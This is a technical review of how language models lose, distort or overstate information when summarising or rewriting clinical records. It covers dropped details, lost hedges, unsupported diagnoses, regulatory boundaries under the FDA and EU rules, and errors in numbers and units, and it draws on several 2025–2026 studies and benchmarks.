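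Models can both understate and overstate clinical findings. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes models that left a blood pressure of 160/100 out of a summary of abnormal findings, or treated a normal heart rate of 95 as abnormal. When the researchers asked about urgency, the models often recommended emergency care for cases that did not need it, such as uncomplicated pneumonia.

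A plain-language rewrite for patients can be accurate but have the wrong tone. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote 20 German cardiology discharge summaries and 12 doctors rated the results. The model correctly described a patent foramen ovale as "a small hole in your heart that has been there since birth", but one doctor warned that this could frighten a patient about a condition that is usually harmless. Another doctor found "a different heartbeat" too superficial a description of atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. In their comments about possible harm, the doctors mentioned insensitive wording and inaccurate information seven times each.

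The effect of tone on readers is less clear. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 people recruited online to read either a radiologist's report or a ChatGPT version of it. The simplified version raised understanding slightly, from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7, and made practically no difference to anxiety. But the participants were not reading about themselves, so they had less reason to be anxious than real patients would. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a study of heart scan reports, found that anxiety rose after the standard report and fell after the patient-friendly one. Everyone read the two in the same order, so the fall may have had other causes. Neither study tested what happens when the tone of a rewrite is wrong.

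### What goes missing

Published audits find that omission is the most common error in consultation notes drafted by AI, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). A summary has to leave things out, so some loss is intended. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) provide the clearest evidence that models also lose information when they aren't asked to shorten the text. They told three small models to paraphrase, in high-quality clinical English, 4.6 million free-text notes from MIMIC, a database of real hospital records.

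For 25 of the notes, another model split the original and the paraphrase into atomic facts and checked each set against the other text. Precision is the share of facts in the paraphrase that the original entails, which equals one minus the faithfulness score above. Recall is the share of facts in the original that the paraphrase entails. It resembles one minus the omission score but covers every fact in the note instead of a chosen list.

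| Model and text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, all 25 notes | 0.903 | 0.587 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, long notes | 0.904 | 0.309 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, long notes in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 |
| Mistral 7B, all 25 notes | 0.972 | 0.812 |
| Mistral 7B, long notes | 0.959 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B, long notes in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 |

When Llama paraphrased notes of more than 2,000 words, it lost about 70% of the facts (a recall of 0.3), but 90% of what it wrote was accurate. A check for unsupported claims alone would have given those paraphrases a good score. The result comes from only five notes, and Mistral did much better on the same five, so the low recall describes one small model rather than language models in general.

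Splitting the notes into chunks of about 150 words restored most of the lost detail but introduced more errors. When the model receives only part of a note, it may fill a gap with something plausible even though the real information is in another chunk. Llama's precision fell from 0.904 to 0.868, while the number of facts in its paraphrases roughly tripled, from 101 to 297 per note. Together, these changes raised the number of unsupported facts from roughly 10 to 39 per note.

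Rust and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they entered the discharge summaries one section at a time. Doctors agreed that the text was complete in 92% of ratings, up from 78% when the model received the whole summary at once. Agreement that it was correct fell from 85% to 80%, a difference of only three ratings out of 60. The model dropped medication doses only when it rewrote whole summaries. Those rewrites had a median of 382 words, compared with 287 for the originals, so lack of space does not explain the missing doses.

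Whether lost detail matters depends on what the reader needs it for. Liu and colleagues trained programs to make predictions from either the original notes or the paraphrases. The paraphrases worked about as well as the originals for predicting death in hospital or readmission within 30 days, but clearly worse for assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on small details and involves nearly 8,000 possible codes. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote exam questions told in patients' own voices before answering them. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts for one voice but only 84% and 81% for two others, and the lost facts largely accounted for the models' remaining loss of accuracy on those two.

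The audience may also matter. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark on hedging, found that models removed more clinical content when rewriting for patients than when summarising for clinicians. Patients are also the readers least likely to notice that content is missing.

In one error listed by Liu and colleagues, a model changed the meaning of a clinical note by dropping three words. The note recorded that a patient "states that he is asymptomatic" with low blood sugar, although other parts of the note described symptoms. The paraphrase omitted "states that he" and said that the patient was asymptomatic, which presented his doubtful report as a clinical finding.

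### When a lost qualifier matters more than an added fact

A rewrite that leaves out "possible haemolysis" adds nothing false, but it can change what the doctor does next. A checker should also flag an average blood pressure of 149/86 where the record has 148/86, although no doctor would treat the patient differently because of that error.

According to *Hyperkalaemia in CKD and diabetes*, a difficult blood draw, a tight tourniquet or a processing delay can raise measured potassium by 0.5 to 1.0 mmol/L. If that happened here, the patient's true potassium would be between 4.3 and 4.8, well within the laboratory's range. A doctor can't work out the true value from the comment, so would usually repeat the test. Without the comment, the doctor may treat the number as real. The possible consequences, according to *A paradigmatic case of haemolysis and pseudohyperkalemia in blood gas analysis*,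 are an avoidable emergency referral or treatment to lower a potassium level that was already normal. This patient's doctor might also stop a blood pressure drug while the blood pressure is rising.

The same comment can matter even when the potassium result appears normal. *Pseudonormokalemia case report* explains that potassium from burst cells can make a low level appear normal. A model that reports only abnormal results would then omit both the result and the comment.

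The missing blood pressure readings are a less serious loss. If the six missing systolic readings had averaged 139, like those of the previous fortnight, the overall average would be 146 instead of 148. They would have had to average 106 for the rise to disappear completely, which is unlikely for this patient. The timing of the gap could matter more. The patient is supposed to take two readings a day, so the six missing readings could be from the last three days. In that case, "over the last 14 days" would describe only the first 11, and the doctor would not know the patient's current blood pressure.

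An omission is also harder to catch. A reader who doubts "149/86" can look it up, but missing information leaves no words in the summary to check, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a study of meeting summaries. Even experts looking for omissions disagree about which ones matter. Two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions for *OmitEHR* (2026). At least one of them judged 141 to be clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

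Some added facts are worse than any of these changes. An invented drug allergy could deny a patient the best treatment, which is more harm than a missing count of readings would do. The haemolysis comment is so important because readers need it to judge how far to trust the potassium result. A rewrite that includes the result should therefore include the comment, preferably in the same sentence.

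## When "possible" becomes "definite"

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits how certain a statement is, such as "possible", "likely" or "cannot exclude". Doctors use hedges to tell each other how strong the evidence for a diagnosis is. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared 983 CT reports from one hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. Appendicitis was present in 95.2% of the patients whose report stated it, 35.5% of those whose report used a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot be excluded", and 0.8% of those whose report ruled it out. A summary that turned "possible appendicitis" into "appendicitis" would be wrong for almost two in three of the patients with hedged reports.

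Changing a hedge can also change a patient's care. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a finding that follow-up imaging was 75% likely after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded", but 2% likely after "benign cyst". If a model shortened the first phrase to "cyst", the patient might not get that scan. Adding a hedge can cause problems too. In a children's emergency department, uncertain ultrasound reports more often led to CT scans and longer stays. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of "possible drug reaction" becoming "drug allergy", which could lead later doctors to avoid a drug that the patient can safely take.

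Some hedges carry little information. When two radiologists reread the 152 hedged appendicitis reports without the scans, they decided that 33 of them meant "no appendicitis". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, notes that radiologists can hedge less when the referring doctor gives them a good clinical history. But a model rewriting a report usually can't tell habitual caution from real doubt, so it should keep the hedge in either case.

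### A benchmark of 9,184 hedges and negations

*Possible or Definite?* measures how well models keep hedges when they rewrite clinical notes. Its 1,200 documents are free text, not structured data. They include sections of hospital discharge summaries and radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. A rule-based program searched them for a list of cues, such as "possible", and linked each cue to its target, the condition or finding it modifies. In "possible pneumonia", the target is "pneumonia". The program found 9,184 such pairs and assigned each to one of five levels.

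| Level | Typical cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may be", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Only under investigation | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each wrote a short handover summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The plain prompt described only the task. The guarded prompt added several rules, such as using only information from the source and keeping its level of detail. One rule was "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

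The three main measures are simple proportions. If S is the set of all pairs and S₊ is the set of pairs whose target still appears in the rewrite, then:

- Target retained rate = |S₊| / |S|
- Uncertainty retained rate = (pairs in S₊ that keep their original level) / |S₊|
- Certainty assertion rate = (pairs in S₊ that lose their cue and become definite) / |S₊|

The table shows each result for the plain prompt first, then for the guarded one. The last column is the product of the first two rates, which gives the share of all pairs that kept both target and level.

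| Task and model | Target retained | Right level, if retained | Made definite, if retained | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% | 24% → 42% |
| Summary, Gemini | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% | 23% → 39% |
| Summary, gpt-oss | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% | 24% → 33% |
| Patient version, Claude | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% | 11% → 16% |
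| Patient version, Gemini | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% | 18% → 22% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 18% → 24% |

With plain prompts, the models kept the right level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the retained targets and turned about two in five into definite statements. Claude's summaries retained 55.25% of the targets and kept the right level for 43.32% of those, so roughly 24% of the original pairs survived intact.

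The other 76% are not necessarily errors, because the summary prompt asked for a concise text with the most important information, and a good handover can leave out "no pneumothorax" from an old scan. The patient prompt, however, did not ask for a shorter text and told the model not to change the meaning, yet the models still dropped more than half of the targets. The program may have counted some of these as dropped only because the model had put them into everyday words.

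The guarded prompt helped every model on both tasks, but the best result was only about 63%. The gains were larger for summaries (12 to 19 percentage points) than for patient versions (7 to 10). Because the prompt added all its rules at once, the rule about hedges may not explain all of the improvement.

Misunderstanding hedges does not seem to be the main reason models lose them. Given 500 short extracts and definitions of the five levels, Gemini chose the right level for 78.4% of the extracts. It did best on plain negations and worst on "possible". Some of its wrong answers may be errors in the benchmark's labels. The test was easier than rewriting, because each extract had one marked target and the model had nothing else to do. The gap between the two tasks still suggests that a separate checking step could catch hedges that the same model loses while writing.

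A standard similarity score would not have revealed the problem. BERTScore, which uses a language model's numerical representations of words to measure how closely two texts match, was between 82% and 86.5% for every combination of model, task and prompt. The guarded rewrites scored slightly higher. But a reader could not tell from a score of 82% that two in five retained targets had become definite, because "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are very similar texts.

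### Problems with the method

Two of the benchmark's authors checked 891 pairs by hand and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly on average. If the program linked a cue to the wrong target, a faithful rewrite could count as a failure.

How the program assesses certainty in the rewrites is a bigger concern. *Possible or Definite?* explains how the program finds a target in a rewrite, but not how it decides the level of certainty around that target. If it searches for the same cues as in the originals, it will miss many paraphrases. The published list of cues for absence includes "no" and "negative for" but not "do not have", the obvious wording for a patient. The program could then count "You do not have pneumonia" as a lost cue.

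This matters because over a third of the pairs are plain negations, which contain no uncertainty for a rewrite to remove, and the paper doesn't give separate rewriting results for each level. Assuming Gemini retained targets equally often at every level, the published averages for its summaries with the plain prompt are compatible with two extremes, both unlikely. If Gemini kept every negation correctly, only about 16% of the real hedges among the retained targets kept their level. If the program instead misread every negation as a definite statement, fewer than 5% of the real hedges became definite.

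The benchmark can also penalize a correct summary. If a note first mentions "possible pneumonia" and later confirms the diagnosis, a good summary would state pneumonia. The benchmark records only the hedged mention, because a plain statement contains no cue, so it would treat the summary as overconfident. The rates for the four possible outcomes (same level, definite, somewhat more certain, less certain) also add up to only 84% to 93% of the retained targets, and the paper does not explain the rest.

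The levels are debatable. "Possible" and "could be" each appear in the cue lists for two levels. The benchmark treats "likely" and "probable" as equally certain, whereas Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues counted "likely appendicitis" as a positive report and "probable appendicitis" as an uncertain one. In *Communication in radiology*, a study at a cancer centre, doctors varied widely in how they ranked such terms, although the average rankings of radiologists and referring physicians were close for many terms. Flagging a missing hedge is therefore easier to justify than flagging "likely" in place of "probable".

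### Evidence from newer models

Other studies, which did not rely on a list of cues, also found lost hedges, though usually at lower rates. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or a similar marker. An LLM judge then compared each original with its paraphrase, both unlabeled, and picked the one that sounded more certain. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the text that came first.

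GPT-5.4 made 16% of the sentences more certain and 3% less certain. The figures were 17% and 10% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 16% and 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models are newer than the three in the benchmark, though no longer the latest. Larger models were not consistently better, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini changed fewer sentences than GPT-5.4.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. On whole reports, the models in the study changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. Most sentences in a full report probably contain no hedge, which would explain part of the difference. Belem and colleagues had also not validated the version of the judge used on whole reports against human ratings.

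They had validated the sentence-level judge with 129 people. Its ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical participant's were, but the participants agreed only weakly with one another.

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali et al., 2026) tested whether patient summaries reflected changes planted in radiology reports, such as replacing "no evidence" with "cannot exclude". Summaries failed to reflect changes to terms of confidence 22.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 19.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the word "suspicious", both models failed more than half the time. They failed less often on changed disease names, in 8% and 12% of cases respectively. An LLM judge decided whether each summary reflected the change, so some of these failures may be the judge's errors. Two radiologists also assessed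 whether summaries preserved certainty, and they agreed with each other about as poorly as the judge agreed with them.

It is still unclear why models lean towards certainty. Belem and colleagues used scientific findings to test whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already accept, and found no meaningful link. They suggest that models may copy the confident style of some of their training text, or that later training may reward decisive answers.

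### Findings that become too general

A summary can also overstate a finding without dropping a word like "possible". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for results about a particular group that became general statements, past-tense results restated in the present tense, and descriptions that became recommendations. The three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Model summaries of medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing such broad claims as summaries by human experts.

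A rewrite can also turn a summary of a patient's readings into a general claim about the patient. For example, "Home blood pressure averaged 148/86 over the last 14 days" might become "the patient's blood pressure is 148/86", which omits that the figure is an average of home readings from a limited period. A checker that looks only for hedges would miss this change because neither sentence contains one.

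Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made this problem worse, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of about 1.9 compared with a simple request for a summary. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible reason, as it found that models rated general statements more highly than laypeople did. A model that rates such statements as credible may not treat them as inaccurate. The guarded prompt in *Possible or Definite?* may have worked better because it named the error to avoid.

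Specific instructions also fail to prevent many changes in certainty. When Belem and colleagues added rules to preserve meaning and certainty and avoid unsupported content, the share of paraphrases of scientific text with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases in certainty had been more common than decreases, but with the rules the two were about equally common.

Adjusting the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, isn't a reliable fix either. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

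### Checking hedges against structured data

The uncertainty in a table of readings lies in missing values, comments, confidence scores and the number of readings behind an average. The table has few hedging words to copy, so the model has to put that uncertainty into words itself. The invented patient's record contains three examples.

| In the record | What is uncertain | Wording that keeps the doubt | Wording that loses it |
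|---|---|---|---|
| Comment "possible haemolysis" | Potassium level in the patient's blood | "Potassium measured 5.3, but haemolysis may have raised the result" | "The patient's potassium is high" |
| 22 of 28 readings | Average for the full 14 days | "Averaged 148/86 across 22 of 28 expected readings" | "Averaged 148/86 over the last 14 days" |
| No earlier potassium result | Whether potassium is changing | "No earlier result for comparison" | "Potassium has risen" |

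In the first row, a checker built for clinical notes would pair "possible" with "haemolysis", but the doubt that matters to the doctor is about the potassium result. If the rewrite left out the comment, the checker would report "haemolysis" as missing but would not flag "potassium is high". A check for structured data needs a rule, written with clinical advice, that a comment about haemolysis casts doubt on the potassium result.

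The uncertainty score that Ayadi and colleagues used is a simpler check. If a record has a missing field or a confidence score below 0.60, the check flags every unhedged claim that contains a word such as "ovulation", "trend" or "normal". It takes little compute and needs no LLM judge, but it applies one result to the whole record, so a missing temperature reading could trigger a flag on a claim about sleep that the record fully supports.

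Searching for hedge words also misses some statements of uncertainty and accepts others that are misplaced. It misses "across 22 of 28 expected readings", which states exactly how incomplete the data are without using a hedge word. It accepts "potassium may have been 5.3", even though the laboratory certainly reported 5.3.

A better check would attach each doubt to the value it affects. Ordinary code could combine the entry and its comment into a plain sentence, such as "Potassium measured 5.3 mmol/L; the sample may be haemolysed". An LLM judge could then compare that sentence with the matching claim in the rewrite, in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did. The judge could accept paraphrases that a word list would miss, and flag both added and lost doubt. If the rewrite mentions potassium but omits the haemolysis, code can flag the omission before the judge runs.

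## When a reading becomes a diagnosis

A rewrite can keep every hedge in the source record and still name or imply a disease or cause that the record does not state. This error is called diagnostic overreach. Going from a reading to a diagnosis takes several steps, and each step requires additional evidence. The table sorts the phrases of the faulty rewrite from the first section by step.

| Step | Faulty rewrite | What the record supports |
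|---|---|---|
| Value | "149/86" | Home readings averaged 148/86 |
| Comparison | "Up" | The average rose by 9 mmHg systolic and 2 mmHg diastolic |
| Descriptive label | "Sharply" | No label for the rise; "high" for the potassium result, with the comment about haemolysis |
| Disease | "Hypertension is worsening", "hyperkalaemia" | No disease |
| Cause | "Despite lisinopril", "caused by lisinopril" | The patient takes lisinopril |
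| Recommendation | "Needs urgent attention" | No recommendation |

"Despite lisinopril" is the easiest of these phrases to overlook. It implies that a doctor prescribed the drug for blood pressure and that the treatment is failing. The record doesn't include the reason for the prescription or its start date, so the patient could be taking lisinopril for heart failure, or could have started it last week.

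Doctors do not always take the steps in this order. After reading the haemolysis comment, a doctor might repeat the potassium test with no disease in mind. That would be sensible, but a rewrite that recommended it would still add something the record does not contain.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that the step from data to a claim and the step from a claim to a decision each need their own justification, even when the data are accurate. They also explain why causes are hard to establish from a record. If two explanations would produce the same data, neither those data nor more of the same kind can show which is true. For example, burst red cells and lisinopril could each cause a potassium result of 5.3. A second sample without haemolysis would rule out burst cells, but if potassium were still high, the cause could be kidney disease rather than lisinopril.

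### Why models add diagnoses

Models likely turn readings into diagnoses partly because of the text they learn from. Medical writing often mentions high blood pressure readings and "hypertension" together, so a model writing about the readings may readily add the word. A blood pressure drug on the medication list, such as lisinopril, can have the same effect. The prompt may also encourage a diagnosis by asking what the readings mean or why they changed.

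The clearest evidence concerns the prompt and comes from *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used structured data from three projects that tracked college students with phone sensors and surveys. It selected 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, then explained each day using three days of data, producing 14,922 explanations in all.

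The open prompt asked what may have caused the change. The bounded prompt added instructions to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observations from inferences, and express uncertainty. An LLM judge then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it named a cause the data did not support. Each explanation's score was its share of yes answers.

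With the open prompt, the judge answered yes to 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset, and to 17% to 22% of the questions about diagnosis, which covered psychological states as well as diseases. These are shares of questions, so they do not show how many explanations contained an error. The models usually described the unusual day correctly, then attributed it to something like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

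The bounded prompt lowered the average score by 37% to 42%. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about 60% in every dataset, but Qwen's fell by only 6% to 18%. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations themselves and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They did not report how often the judge agreed with them.

Both prompts asked for an explanation, so the experiment shows that limits help when someone asks a model for a cause. It does not show how often models add one to a plain summary without being asked.

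The study also did not isolate the effect of word pairings or drug cues, although one result is relevant to cues. Scores with the open prompt were highest for the dataset that included each student's classes and deadlines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details could help a model invent a plausible story about stress or workload. But within that dataset, adding the classes and deadlines to the prompt barely changed the score (0.167 without them, 0.168 with them), so scores may differ between datasets for other reasons. A direct test of drug cues would give a model the same blood pressure readings with and without lisinopril on the medication list, then count how often it wrote "hypertension" in each case.

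### Detecting diagnoses and causes

A program can look for diagnostic overreach in five steps:

1. Find the disease terms in the rewrite. Software trained on medical text can do this, and in the faulty rewrite it should find "hypertension" and "hyperkalaemia".
2. Work out what the rewrite claims about each term. "No sign of pneumonia" denies a disease, and "her mother had diabetes" is about someone else.
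3. Look for each disease in the problem list and then in the rest of the record, allowing for synonyms such as "high blood pressure". The matching entry needs the same scrutiny, because "family history of diabetes" in the record does not support "the patient has diabetes".
4. Search for causal wording, such as "caused by", "due to" and "despite", and for advisory wording, such as "needs", "should" and "urgent". Check whether the record contains the same link or advice.
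5. Flag whatever has no match.

This procedure would flag both diseases, both causal phrases and "needs urgent attention" in the faulty rewrite. It would miss the wrong average and the word "sharply", which need other checks.

Hedged claims should go through these checks too. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if the data contain no evidence of stress. Similarly, "possibly caused by lisinopril" adds a cause that is not in the record, and a checker that looked only for overconfident wording would accept it.

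Word lists flag some sentences that make no causal claim and miss others that imply one. "Next blood test due in March" would be flagged for "due", though it states no cause. "Potassium has been high since the patient started lisinopril" contains no causal phrase, but most readers would infer that lisinopril raised the potassium.

### False alarms about pregnancy

Ayadi and colleagues used the first three steps, in a simple form, to score their menstrual health summaries. One program extracted disease terms and another removed those that were negated. If D_Y is the set of disease terms left in summary Y, and X is the record written out as text, then:

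M_diag = 1 if D_Y ⊈ X, and 0 otherwise

A summary therefore scores 1 if even one of its disease terms is missing from the record. The average score is the share of summaries with at least one such term.

When the researchers read the summaries flagged for diagnostic overreach, they found that nearly all the flags came from the terms "pregnancy" and "ectopic pregnancy". The models had used these terms to explain ovulation and the fertile window, and had not told anyone that she was pregnant. The flags had made the safeguards seem to backfire, because measured overreach rose substantially when the prompt included rules, one of which was not to suggest any disease, and rose again when it included definitions of medical terms.

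When the researchers excluded both terms, the rate fell to zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B under every prompt, and to at most 0.6% for Phi-4-mini. Five of the 4,500 summaries were still flagged.

The correction removed the false alarms but also lets some diagnoses through. Ayadi and colleagues justify it by noting that pregnancy is not a disease, but an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, is a dangerous condition. A summary that told a patient her cramps might be an ectopic pregnancy would now pass. A better fix would be to exempt only sentences that are not about this patient, such as "Pregnancy is most likely around ovulation".

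The metric also drops negated terms, so it would not flag "you do not have endometriosis", which a record of cramps and sleep cannot support either. It misses diseases that the text implies but does not name. "Your tablets are no longer controlling the problem" and "your kidneys are struggling to clear potassium" contain no disease term, but a patient would probably conclude from either that something is wrong. The highest rate of flagged summaries was 0.6%, but nobody checked a sample of the summaries that passed, so the true rate of overreach could be higher.

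The records also contained little that might prompt a model to add a diagnosis, since they included no drugs or laboratory results that would point to a particular disease. The invented patient's data include both drugs and laboratory results of this kind.

An LLM judge can look for implied diseases if it is prompted to identify what a reader would conclude about the patient's health. Zhu and colleagues asked somewhat similar questions about unsupported psychological states and wording that made a change seem more serious than the data justified. This may partly explain why they found so much more overreach than Ayadi and colleagues did, although their prompts also asked for causes and their scores measure something different. However, a judge's verdict is harder to verify than a match against a word list. It would make sense to use both, with the word list catching named diseases with little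 computation and the judge checking whatever passes.

### Where regulators draw the line

Naming a disease can also affect whether software counts as a medical device, and therefore whether its maker must meet requirements such as review before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its position in January 2026 in two guidance documents, which are not legally binding.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software for clinicians. Under US law, such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

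- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It works with medical information, such as a potassium result or a blood pressure reading.
- It supports a clinician's decisions without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
- It enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

Software that gives one specific diagnosis normally does not meet the criterion of supporting a clinician's judgement. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review and finalise. The tool may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. "Hyperkalaemia, caused by lisinopril" would not fit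 that description, because the laboratory has raised an alternative explanation.

The FDA advises makers to identify the input data, explain in plain language how the software works, and report how well it performed in testing, so that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. For the invented patient, that would include the haemolysis comment and the six missing blood pressure readings, so a summary that omitted them would be harder to defend as reviewable.

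The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, which increases when people have to act quickly. A product designed to give warnings such as "needs urgent attention" would therefore probably be a device.

Home blood pressure readings, which the invented patient takes twice a day, are a borderline case under the FDA's rule about patterns. The FDA accepts occasional vital signs as medical information but treats continuous glucose readings as a pattern. In its examples, hourly oxygen and heart rate readings also count as a pattern, while a tool that uses daily blood pressure readings fails for other reasons.

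The exemption for clinicians' software does not cover software for patients. Software that gives patients recommendations about a disease meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk products. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains when the agency will consider a product to promote general health rather than diagnose or treat disease.

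Under this policy, a non-invasive wearable can show blood pressure values, ranges and trends if the maker has validated the values and intends them only for wellness. The product falls outside the policy if its interface or labelling refers to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold, or if it recommends treatment. It may suggest that the user see a health professional, but the suggestion must not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. An app could therefore show "your average was 148/86, up from 139/84", but not "your average is in the range for hypertension".

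This is more permissive than the FDA's earlier position. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that the agency had treated blood pressure products as medical devices because of the inherent link between blood pressure and conditions such as hypertension. In July 2025, the FDA sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. The National Law Review reports that the FDA objected to daily blood pressure estimates and the phrase "medical grade".

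The wellness policy would probably not cover the invented patient's summary, because the summary is meant to inform medical care and the FDA lists ordinary blood pressure monitors among the products outside the policy. For a product that does qualify, diagnostic overreach is a legal risk as well as a medical one, because a language model could display a disease name the maker never intended to show. It is unclear how the FDA would treat an occasional error of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the policy does not specifically address products that use AI.

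European Union rules put less weight on particular words. Under the European Commission's decision steps, software may be a medical device if it does more with data than store, archive, communicate or search it, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. Whether it qualifies depends mainly on the purpose the maker claims for it, according to *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide to the EU guidance by the consultancy OpenRegulatory.

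Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation then sets the risk class. Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes", as the Johner Institute quotes the rule, belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, and in a higher one if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A doctor might change a prescription because of a sentence about potassium, so a summary tool that leaves out disease names could still fall under this rule. Rule 11 also makes no exception for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. The same tool could therefore be exempt in the United States and a regulated device in Europe.

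### Should a rewrite avoid disease names?

A developer could apply the wellness policy's restrictions to every rewrite and ban disease names. Code can easily enforce this ban, and the readings remain in the text for a clinician to interpret. The ban also avoids prompting a busy doctor to accept a diagnosis nobody has made.

But a ban would remove facts as well as guesses. If the problem list included heart failure, the doctor would need to know that to understand why the patient takes lisinopril. A crude filter might count "haemolysis" as a disease and delete the comment that matters most. A model that cannot write "hypertension" may also write something vaguer, such as "signs of strain on your heart", which is no better supported and is harder for a program to detect.

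Clinicians can lose useful interpretation too. Some combinations of findings point strongly to one diagnosis, and a doctor with three minutes to read a chart may miss it in a list of numbers. The FDA's new tolerance for single diagnoses partly reflects this concern. Its 2022 guidance drew criticism, including from the current chairman of the Senate health committee. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics thought the agency had added conditions the law did not require and was holding back useful software.

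The objections are stronger against a ban on words than against a ban on inferences. A rewrite can name any disease named in the record, as long as it keeps the record's meaning. Software that suggests new diagnoses to clinicians can show them in a separate, labelled part of the screen, with the evidence for and against each one. That would be a different product from a summary and would need its own testing.

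For the invented patient, a summary for the doctor could read: "Home blood pressure averaged 148/86 across 22 of 28 expected readings. The patient takes lisinopril. The problem list does not mention hypertension." The record supports every statement, and a doctor would quickly see that a diagnosis might be missing from the list. A ban on disease names would delete the last sentence. In a summary for the patient, that sentence would be more likely to confuse than help, so it makes sense for the doctor to check for a missing diagnosis first.

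## Errors in numbers, units, dates and trends

A summary that invents no diagnoses can still report the wrong blood pressure. Numbers should be the easiest part of a rewrite to check, because the record usually has one right answer that code can look up. But a number in a sentence comes with a test, a unit, a date and often a comparison, and a mistake in any of these changes what the number means.

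| Error | Faulty wording | Invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied value | "Home readings averaged 149/86" | 148/86 |
| Wrong unit | "Potassium was 5.3 mg/dL" | 5.3 mmol/L |
| Wrong rounding | "Potassium was about 5" | 5.3, above the upper limit of 5.1 |
| Swapped values | "Blood pressure fell from 148/86 to 139/84" | It rose from 139/84 to 148/86 |
| Wrong side of the body | "Left-arm blood pressure" | No arm recorded |
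| Old result given as current | "Blood pressure now averages 139/84" | That was the previous 14 days |
| Wrong baseline | "Up 9 mmHg since last year" | Up 9 mmHg on the previous 14 days |
| Unsupported trend word | "Up sharply" | Up 9 mmHg systolic, 2 mmHg diastolic |

Small slips in wording can cause large errors. A potassium of 5.3 mg/dL equals about 1.4 mmol/L, which is dangerously low. In the sentence with swapped values, all four numbers belong to this patient, but a doctor would conclude that the blood pressure is improving.

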